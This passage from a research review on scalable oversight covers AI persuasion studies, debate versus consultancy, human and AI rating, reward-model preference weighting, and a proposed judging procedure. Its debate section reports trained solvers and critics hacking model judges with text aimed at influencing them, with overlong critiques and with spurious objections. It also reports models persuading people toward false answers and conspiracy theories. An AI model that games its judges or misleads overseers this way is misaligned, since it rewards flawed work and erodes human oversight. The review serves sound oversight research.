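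An ordinary product update had a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as the same size and attribute the difference to later training. An organiser who had measured judges' resistance to persuasion with the earlier version would have had to measure it again, despite the unchanged product name.

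The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, was the best predictor of persuasion. The systems that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate, so selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy as a side effect.

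### Persuasion by AI and by skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued for, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

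The AI's advantage came with much longer replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell from about 14 points to 10, about the same as for debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more, but the result is a reason for organisers to control how much a system can say to a judge.

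People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A judge's report of feeling well informed is therefore little evidence that the information was true.

A final experiment found effects on behaviour too. After a conversation, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7. The effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This fading would offer little protection in AI oversight, because judges usually give their verdict as soon as they have read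 the argument.

Chatbots can have far less influence in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, support for a specific payment had moved 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued, a change too small to distinguish from zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

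The gap seems to exist mainly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added prompts about economic news, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the first group. Velez and colleagues also tested a covertly slanted chatbot on people they had asked to discuss social media. It moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the eight weeks of covert argument about basic income and 0.36 for the open conversation. Judges in AI oversight are in a similar position to the people assigned to discuss social media, because their job is to read about the disputed subject. The small effect of covert persuasion in everyday use therefore offers little reassurance about judges.

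### Arguing for true answers and for false ones

To test whether persuasion corrects people's mistakes, experimenters have to vary whether the AI argues for the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz experiment that did this. People answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a person or a language model that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful.

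| Persuader | Right answers when working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People paid for success | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 (partly different questions) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Claude was better than people at persuading quiz takers to choose an answer, whether it was correct or incorrect. A persuader that argued for correct and incorrect answers equally often would have left accuracy about the same or slightly lower.

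The quiz takers gave no first verdicts, but the answers of those who worked alone can stand in for the missing verdicts. About 30% of these answers were wrong. Claude's true arguments lowered that share by 12 points, a net correction rate of about 41%. Its false arguments lowered the share of right answers by 15 points from 70%, a net misleading rate of about 22%. People were easier to correct than to mislead, but the ratio of the two rates, 1.9, was too low to raise accuracy. People who are right 70% of the time at first need a ratio of at least 2.4.

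Quiz takers also grew more wary of Claude's false arguments with practice, agreeing with them about 1.6 points less with each question. Their agreement with Claude's true arguments did not fall significantly, and their agreement with human persuaders did not change. After staying confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, quiz takers agreed with Claude 61% of the time on later questions, instead of 73%. Judges may therefore learn to recognise one system's unreliable arguments. But the models in the quiz did not learn from the quiz takers, whereas a system in training would learn from its judges.

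Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people who were unsure to begin with resisted falsehood less. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and a language model argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. If true and false arguments move unsure judges equally far, such a judge's change of mind is not evidence that the new position is right.

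The size of a change may be slightly more informative. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. In the quiz, people may have resisted false answers better because they already knew something about many of the questions.

Costello and colleagues also told the model to use only accurate information. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11. This improvement was partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory when it had to stick to the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was still somewhat persuasive. This is because true statements can mislead if the writer selects them carefully or leaves out their context, and checking each claim separately will not catch that.

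Results also varied greatly between systems. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14 points. Both models received the same instructions and the participants came from the same pool, so a misleading rate measured with one model would have been badly wrong for the other.

Correcting false claims afterwards worked well in the first experiment. Participants who had heard the case for a theory were told that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it started. This supports letting judges hear a rebuttal before they decide, but judges in a real debate would not be told that one side had deceived them. The experiment also did not test whether a false rebuttal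 could undo a true argument in the same way.

### What an opponent adds when the judge is a model

The best evidence on whether an opponent limits judge hacking during training comes from experiments with language models as both debaters and judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

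Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. Its solutions increasingly contained text aimed at influencing the judge. The judge's checking became more superficial, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Averaging the judge's eight votes did not prevent this.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

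Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words. Debate with a single critique protected this judge less well, partly because the judge believed false accusations made by the critic. Letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy almost up to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge. The stronger judge had gained nothing from this extra turn in preliminary tests.

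The critic can also hack the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but made some errors harder to explain. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless organisers restrict the players. They also cite similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

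Having the judge compare two solutions without a critic did not replace the critic's help. The solver learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it exploited verdicts on single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Human feedback may have the same problem, since people often give it by choosing between two answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, without training any models. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In debate, a critic could either agree with the solution or dispute it.

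Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly because the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution does more damage in training than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards a system for flawed work, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward for good work.

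The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' result, since their extra turn helped only when the judge was too weak to check the mathematics and the critic had learned to bluff. Elasky and colleagues used models that had not been trained to win, so their critics had less training in making false objections sound convincing.

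In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Those judges also checked the work themselves much less often after reading a critic's objections, and tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a critic helps only when it can spot errors the judge would miss and the judge still checks the critic's objections.

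## Rating work at AI developers

AI developers mainly ask people to judge everyday outputs, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's sentence is true or which of two replies is better. AI systems can now make many of these judgments, often more accurately than the people developers hire. Developers therefore have to decide which cases still need a person, and what to do when those people are unsure or disagree.

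### Sending the machine's doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot wrote in reply to real users. The researchers recruited raters online, who researched each sentence and judged whether it was accurate. The study took the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking as the right answer, so "right" means agreement with better-trained raters.

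Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). An AI rater, which searched the web and cited evidence, was right 87.7% of the time. But it did worse than people on the sentences it was unsure about, so Jain and colleagues divided the work:

1. The AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, and a program discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33.
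2. The most common verdict became the AI's verdict, and the share of attempts that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. With two possible verdicts, this is always between 0.5 and 1.
3. If the confidence was above 0.62, the AI's verdict stood.
4. If it was 0.62 or lower, the majority of the human raters decided.

People decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. They were right on 71.3% of these, while the AI was right on 60.5%, so using the human verdicts raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

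This procedure uses the AI's confidence. The raters also reported how sure they were, on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not use those answers, so we do not know whether doing so would have improved the result. They chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best totals on the same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones, although a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

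The published figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. People never decided those sentences, so even perfect human verdicts on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Repeated attempts expose random errors, but the AI appears confident when it makes the same mistake every time.

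### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI rater's work and compared them with a tenth group that had no help. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
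|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them when the AI was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence, but without its reasoning, also made raters significantly less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Quotations alone did not have this effect, perhaps because a passage from a web page can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not stop them from relying too much on the AI's verdicts.

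Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If the nine comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong nearly one time in five, so the finding needs replicating.

One group saw a simple form of debate, in which the AI rater argued for both "accurate" and "inaccurate". This group had the lowest accuracy of the ten, 64.9%, though not significantly below the unaided group. Its raters did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the arguments. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as in any other group.

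Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

### The benefit faded with practice

That figure overstates the value of the quotations, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on raters who by then had more practice.

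| Who decided the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first round | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotations, some with practice | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, later round | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations, later round | 90.5% |
| People with the AI's full output, later round | 88.9% |

Single unaided ratings were now 82.7% accurate on the whole set, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotations now added only 0.2 points to the total. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Comparisons between rounds are rough because the later round had fewer ratings per sentence. Within that round, though, no kind of help clearly improved on practised people working alone.

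The division of cases between people and AI raters will also change as AI raters improve. The AI rater here was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people would probably outperform a current model on fewer sentences.

### How a rater's doubt enters a reward model

When developers train a reward model, they usually ask raters which of two replies is better and often by how much. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to discard the strength of the preference.

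The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a score r and assumes that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

When two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring reply to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, −log σ(d), where d is the lead of the reply that the rater preferred and σ(d) is the probability for that lead. The loss doesn't take into account how strong the preference was, so a rater who barely preferred one reply has the same influence as one who found the other reply terrible.

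Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways in which developers have added the strength of the preference:

- **Margin:** the loss becomes −log σ(d − m), which demands a larger lead for stronger preferences. Meta used this in *Llama 2* (2023), with m set to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure".
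- **Scaling:** the loss becomes −m log σ(d), so a strong preference counts as several weak ones. NVIDIA used this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), with m set to 3, 2 or 1.
- **Soft labels:** the loss becomes −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), where p is the assumed probability that the preference is right. One version sets p to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, from the strongest preference to the weakest.

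Each method's effect is clearest in how strongly a single verdict pushes the two scores apart. Suppose the preferred reply's score is already 1 higher.

| Method | Push from a "significantly better" verdict | Push from a "slightly better" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaling | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft labels | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Soft labels are the only one of these methods that can reduce a lead. With p at 0.75, training increases the lead until it reaches 1.1, the log-odds of 0.75, and reduces any lead larger than that. The other methods always push for a larger lead, however hesitant the rater was. In *Llama 2*, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, but it also drove scores toward the extremes. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because it helped less after the company scaled up its data.

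Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by intuition. Their method treats a rater's label as depending on where the lead falls among a set of thresholds, and it estimates the thresholds along with the scores during training. On new pairs, the method predicted the rater's label to within one level about 85% of the time.

But all raters share one set of thresholds, even though they may use the labels differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected through two contractors. One contractor's raters mostly chose "better", while the other's gave hesitant verdicts much more often. The paper suggests that the contractors may have trained their raters differently, or that the second group had easier questions. If training was the cause, a margin would have given one contractor's raters more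 influence for reasons unrelated to the replies.

### What the strength of a preference measures

"Slightly better" can mean that the difference is small or that the rater is unsure. A rater can be certain that one reply is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better. The lowest category in Llama 2's rating scale combined "negligibly better" with "unsure". A margin treats the rating as the size of the difference, while a soft label treats it as a probability.

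Asking the same person again can test whether the label reflects certainty. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to their own chatbot questions, and ten of them repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better" and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers then excluded the slight preferences when training and testing their main model.

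That may have been too drastic. If each verdict independently matches a person's stable preference with probability q, the two verdicts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The observed agreement rates then imply that q is about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones, ignoring ties. With these values, the log-odds rule for weighting votes would give a slight preference about half the weight of a strong one.

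In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong preferences predict another rater's verdict. Using NVIDIA's data, they set aside one rater's verdict on each pair of replies and looked at the pairs where the remaining raters agreed on the better reply. The rater who was set aside agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others' preferences were weak and 100% of the time when they were stronger.

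The perfect agreement almost certainly results from how NVIDIA had filtered the data. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, kept the three closest ratings for each pair, and discarded the pair if those differed by more than 2. Under that rule, the three raters could prefer different replies only if each called their preferred reply "slightly better". The test could therefore hardly have found a strong preference that another rater disagreed with. Khorasani and colleagues say their result does not show that preference strength is calibrated.

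### How often raters agree

Filtering also makes published agreement hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 after removing outlying ratings and disputed pairs. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 in the unfiltered ratings behind two earlier datasets. The rating tasks differed somewhat, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

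Agreement also depends on what raters have to decide. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compared whole pieces of professional work, taking over an hour for each comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts comparing research reports. These experts agreed more about reports on law and science than about those on the arts and daily life.

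Agreement can be almost perfect when raters only have to check specific facts. For *MKA*, a Google DeepMind test of professional tasks, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts decide whether each piece of work met criteria such as containing a particular calculated value. Pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time. But the expert who wrote each task had already decided what the right value was, and a second expert had reviewed it. If both had missed a mistake, all three raters would have repeated it, and their agreement would not have revealed the mistake.

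An AI grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of these criteria. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those they marked as passed. If its verdicts were used as a reward, they would therefore be more likely to reward faulty work than to withhold credit for good work.

Written criteria do not produce such agreement when they require judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by doctors on whether chatbot replies met criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual doctors reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for strict and lenient judges would therefore have done little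 to reduce disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the user's question was ambiguous or left out relevant context. Doctors disagreed no more than usual when the medical evidence itself was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remained specific to the case.

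### Error, taste or no opinion

When raters disagree, developers have to decide whether to correct the disagreement or preserve it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or other mistakes, and as signal when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one of the two datasets and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these disputed pairs to find the most common causes of disagreement. More than 75% of the disputes involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. Errors in a reply contributed to 14% of the disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other. A dispute could have several causes.

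Most of this disagreement is about taste, and a majority vote treats the larger group's taste as correct. When Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on the data, the models favoured one reply about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, and it was better at recognising disputed pairs.

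Discarding disputed pairs avoids imposing the majority's taste, but it also removes the cases that oversight most needs, where one rater noticed an error that the others missed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes removing only labels that are verifiably wrong and keeping the remaining variation as a distribution. This works where someone can verify the error, which is often impossible when the AI system knows more than its judges.

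Some disagreement does reflect values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose among replies that expressed, for example, religious or secular attitudes. Preferences varied widely within every country, while English replies from 21 language models matched only 41% of them. The result shows that raters cannot express a preference if none of the replies on offer reflects it. It does not show how much ordinary disagreement between raters comes from values, because the researchers hand-picked model-generated replies to bring out such differences.

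Raters may also have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had never thought about and later gave different answers. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistent raters' answers leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing any group of raters would overturn some close majorities, but would be less likely to move the averages that far.

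Asking a rater the same question more than once can identify raters who answer almost at random, but not those who understand the question differently from everyone else. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, some raters take "helpful" to mean informative, others emotionally supportive, and others practical. Each rater could give the same answer every time, and combining their votes would still mix answers to three different questions.

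## A judging procedure built from this evidence

The nine steps below are for questions that have a right answer, even if the judges cannot easily find it. They don't suit disputes about taste. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and several steps rest on theory or on results from related fields.

| Step | Support so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Each judge privately gives a first verdict as a probability | Tested as a measurement, but nobody knows how it affects later verdicts |
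| 2. The judge reads both sides, in an order that varies between judges | Tested: in two experiments, debate misled fewer people than consultancy |
| 3. The judge privately gives a second verdict | Tested as a measurement |
| 4. Organisers mix in known-answer cases | Inferred |
| 5. Organisers rescale each judge's confidence to fit that judge's record | Inferred from theory and from measured overconfidence |
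| 6. Organisers cap every weight | Simulation and arithmetic only |
| 7. Organisers count the votes before any discussion | Partly tested: discussion often failed to help, but the comparison with voting was not a fair one |
| 8. Fresh judges re-examine a sample of changed verdicts | Inferred |
| 9. Judges and panels may answer "undecided", and someone better placed decides | Partly tested: setting doubtful verdicts aside raised accuracy |

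### Two private verdicts and a balanced hearing

Each judge gives a first verdict before reading anything. Organisers need it to distinguish judges who were already right from those whom the arguments corrected. Neither the other judges nor the AI systems see this verdict. Carro and colleagues also kept their judges' prior beliefs from the debaters. A debater with access to a judge's prior beliefs could tailor its case to that judge.

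Recording a first verdict takes little time, but it may make judges reluctant to change their minds. The experiment on reviewer anchoring found no significant sign of this, but the experiment was small. Organisers can check by letting a random tenth of judges skip the first verdict and comparing their final accuracy with that of the rest.

Hearing both sides roughly doubles the reading, but it is worth the time because an opponent lowers the misleading rate, by about half in the experiment on COVID-19 claims. The order of the arguments also matters, because earlier work found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. For this reason, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time. They also produced every debate in both orders. When debaters write simultaneously, they can reply to each other only in the next round, so a debate needs at least two rounds. Organisers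 should also limit the length of each turn, as Kenton and colleagues did to stop their critic from hacking the judge.

Judges give their second verdict in private so that they do not conform to one another. A judge who has just switched should read one more round before giving that verdict, as Michael and colleagues suggested.

### Known-answer cases

The later steps depend on how often judges start out right, how often the arguments correct or mislead them, and how far their confidence can be trusted. Known-answer cases can be used to measure all three. They may also help judges stay alert. AISI points out that people who audit an AI system may see material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to keep watching for rare failures. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

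If one case in ten has a known answer, a tenth of the judges' verdicts don't help decide open cases. Planted errors can also distort verdicts on the open cases, because judges who see many of them will come to expect errors and reject more good answers.

Estimating how often arguments correct or mislead judges takes many cases with known answers. Suppose judges give 100 verdicts on such cases, and half are wrong at first. After the arguments, 20 of the 50 wrong verdicts become right and 5 of the 50 right verdicts become wrong. The correction rate is then four times the misleading rate, but the margin of error on that ratio runs from 1.6 to 9.8. With 1,000 verdicts, which five-judge panels could give on 200 cases, it narrows to between 3.0 and 5.3. The true margins are wider, because judges of the same case tend to make the same mistakes. Organisers should therefore estimate the two rates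 for the whole pool of judges rather than for each judge.

The known-answer cases must also resemble the real ones. The AI system now in training should argue them, sometimes for the false answer, because tests with an older system may greatly underestimate how often judges are misled. The cases should include more than typical human mistakes, since *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that AI agents will make errors unlike human ones. A system that could recognise the known-answer cases might also behave well only on those.

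Organisers can tell judges whether they were right after they give a verdict. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate, describes giving judges this feedback so that they learn from each question. But judges who know the answer cannot judge the same case again.

### Paying judges for honest probabilities

Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score is an example of a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a judge expects to earn most by reporting honestly. Another such rule pays

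bonus = 1 − (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer. Suppose a judge believes that answer A has probability q of being right, but reports p. The bonus is 1 − (1 − p)² if A is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong. Weighting these by q and 1 − q gives

expected bonus = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when p = q and lowers the bonus otherwise. Paying the judge p instead rewards exaggeration. The table shows what a judge who is really 70% sure would expect to earn.

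| Reported probability | Expected pay under the proper rule | Expected pay if the bonus is just p |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who puts 100% on the wrong answer loses an infinite amount. The bonus here always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to pay as a share of a fixed sum. However, a judge loses little by exaggerating slightly. If the maximum bonus is £1, overstating confidence by 10 percentage points costs a penny on average.

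Organisers can pay judges for accuracy only on cases with known answers, and they should not reveal beforehand which cases those are. Paying judges for agreeing with the majority would reward them for predicting one another. A single prize for the best judge would bring back exaggeration, because someone who has to beat hundreds of others is more likely to win by reporting extreme probabilities. To encourage judges to take care over both verdicts, organisers can pick one of the two at random and base the payment on its accuracy.

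Paying judges for accuracy cannot give them knowledge they lack. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident even under a proper scoring rule, and Google DeepMind's raters relied too much on the AI's verdicts despite a bonus for accuracy.

### Rescaling and capping confidence

Rescaling replaces a judge's stated confidence with the accuracy their record supports. In Michael and colleagues' study, when judges reported at least 95% confidence after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Treating a 95% verdict from such a judge as 88% lowers its log-odds weight from 2.94 to 1.99.

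Few judges will have enough known-answer cases to check every level of confidence separately. A simpler method multiplies all of a judge's log-odds by one number, estimated from the judge's record. A multiplier of about 0.68 turns 95% into 88%, 99% into 96% and 70% into 64%. A judge with a short record can start with the multiplier for the whole pool. This method assumes that a judge overstates log-odds by the same proportion at every level of confidence, which may be false. Carro and colleagues did not rescale the confidence of their human panels before weighting the votes, so their experiment did not test this step.

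After rescaling, organisers cap each vote at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, so that no single judge has too much influence. In the earlier example of a panel with one excellent judge, the cap lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### The weight of a changed verdict

Suppose a judge first chose B and chose A after reading the arguments. If A is right, the judge started out wrong and the arguments corrected the mistake, which has probability (1 − a)c. Here a is the share of judges whose first verdict is right and c is the correction rate. If B is right, the judge started out right and the arguments misled them, which has probability ah, where h is the misleading rate. By Bayes' rule, the two verdicts together multiply the odds of A by

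(1 − a)c/(ah) = (c/h) × (1 − a)/a.

The factor c/h is what the switch contributes. The factor (1 − a)/a comes from the first verdict, which was for B and still counts against A. For a judge who chose A both times, the odds of A rise by

a(1 − h)/((1 − a)(1 − c)) = ((1 − h)/(1 − c)) × a/(1 − a).

If half the judges start out right, the first verdict carries no information and only the factors with c and h remain. For the cautious judges in the earlier example (c = 0.4, h = 0.1), a switch gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the new answer, and holding firm gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of the original one. For the pliable judges (c = 0.6, h = 0.3), the odds are 2 to 1 after a switch and 1.75 to 1 after holding firm. If c = h, the arguments move right and wrong judges equally often, so a switch provides no evidence and only the first verdict does.

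A judge's switch supports the new answer only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a), which is also the condition for hearing the arguments to raise accuracy. If c/h is less than a/(1 − a), a judge's move from B to A is evidence for B.

Organisers can find these weights without the formula by using cases with known answers. They can calculate the share of switched verdicts that were right and the share of unchanged verdicts that were right, then convert each share into odds. Two experiments with human judges show how much these shares vary.

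| | Switched verdicts that were right | Unchanged verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 64% | 73% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 48% | 67% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (three groups) | 70% | 55% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 47% | 50% |

After consultancy, switched verdicts were no more reliable than chance in either experiment. After debate, they were less reliable than unchanged verdicts in Rahman and colleagues' experiment and more reliable in Carro and colleagues'. The judges' starting accuracy largely explains this difference. About 63% of Rahman and colleagues' judges started out right, so their first verdicts were already more likely to be right than wrong, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges started near chance. If half of Rahman and colleagues' judges had started out right, with the same correction and misleading rates,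 the odds of being right would have been 3 to 1 for a switched verdict and about 1.5 to 1 for an unchanged one.

Each simple rule for handling switched verdicts works in one special case. Using only first verdicts is correct when c = h. Dropping the judges who switched is correct when c/h equals a/(1 − a), because a switched verdict is then right half the time. Counting every second verdict equally is correct when switched and unchanged verdicts are equally reliable. An organiser who has not measured the rates cannot know which case applies.

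A judge's second stated probability already reflects the arguments, so adding separate weights for that probability and for a switched verdict would count the same evidence twice. It is safer to keep two calibration records, one for switched verdicts and one for unchanged ones, and rescale each second probability using the matching record.

### A panel of five

Suppose all five judges on a panel first choose B. After the debate, two switch to A and three stay with B. For simplicity, we ignore stated confidence and treat the judges' errors as independent.

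If the judges are cautious and half of them usually start out right, the two switches multiply the odds of A by 4 × 4 = 16. The three judges who stayed with B multiply the odds of B by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The odds therefore favor A by 4.7 to 1, even though all five judges initially chose B and three still did at the end. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of judges who cast the same votes.

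| Judges | A switch counts | Holding firm counts | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, half start out right | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | A, 83% |
| Pliable, half start out right | 2 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 | B, 57% |
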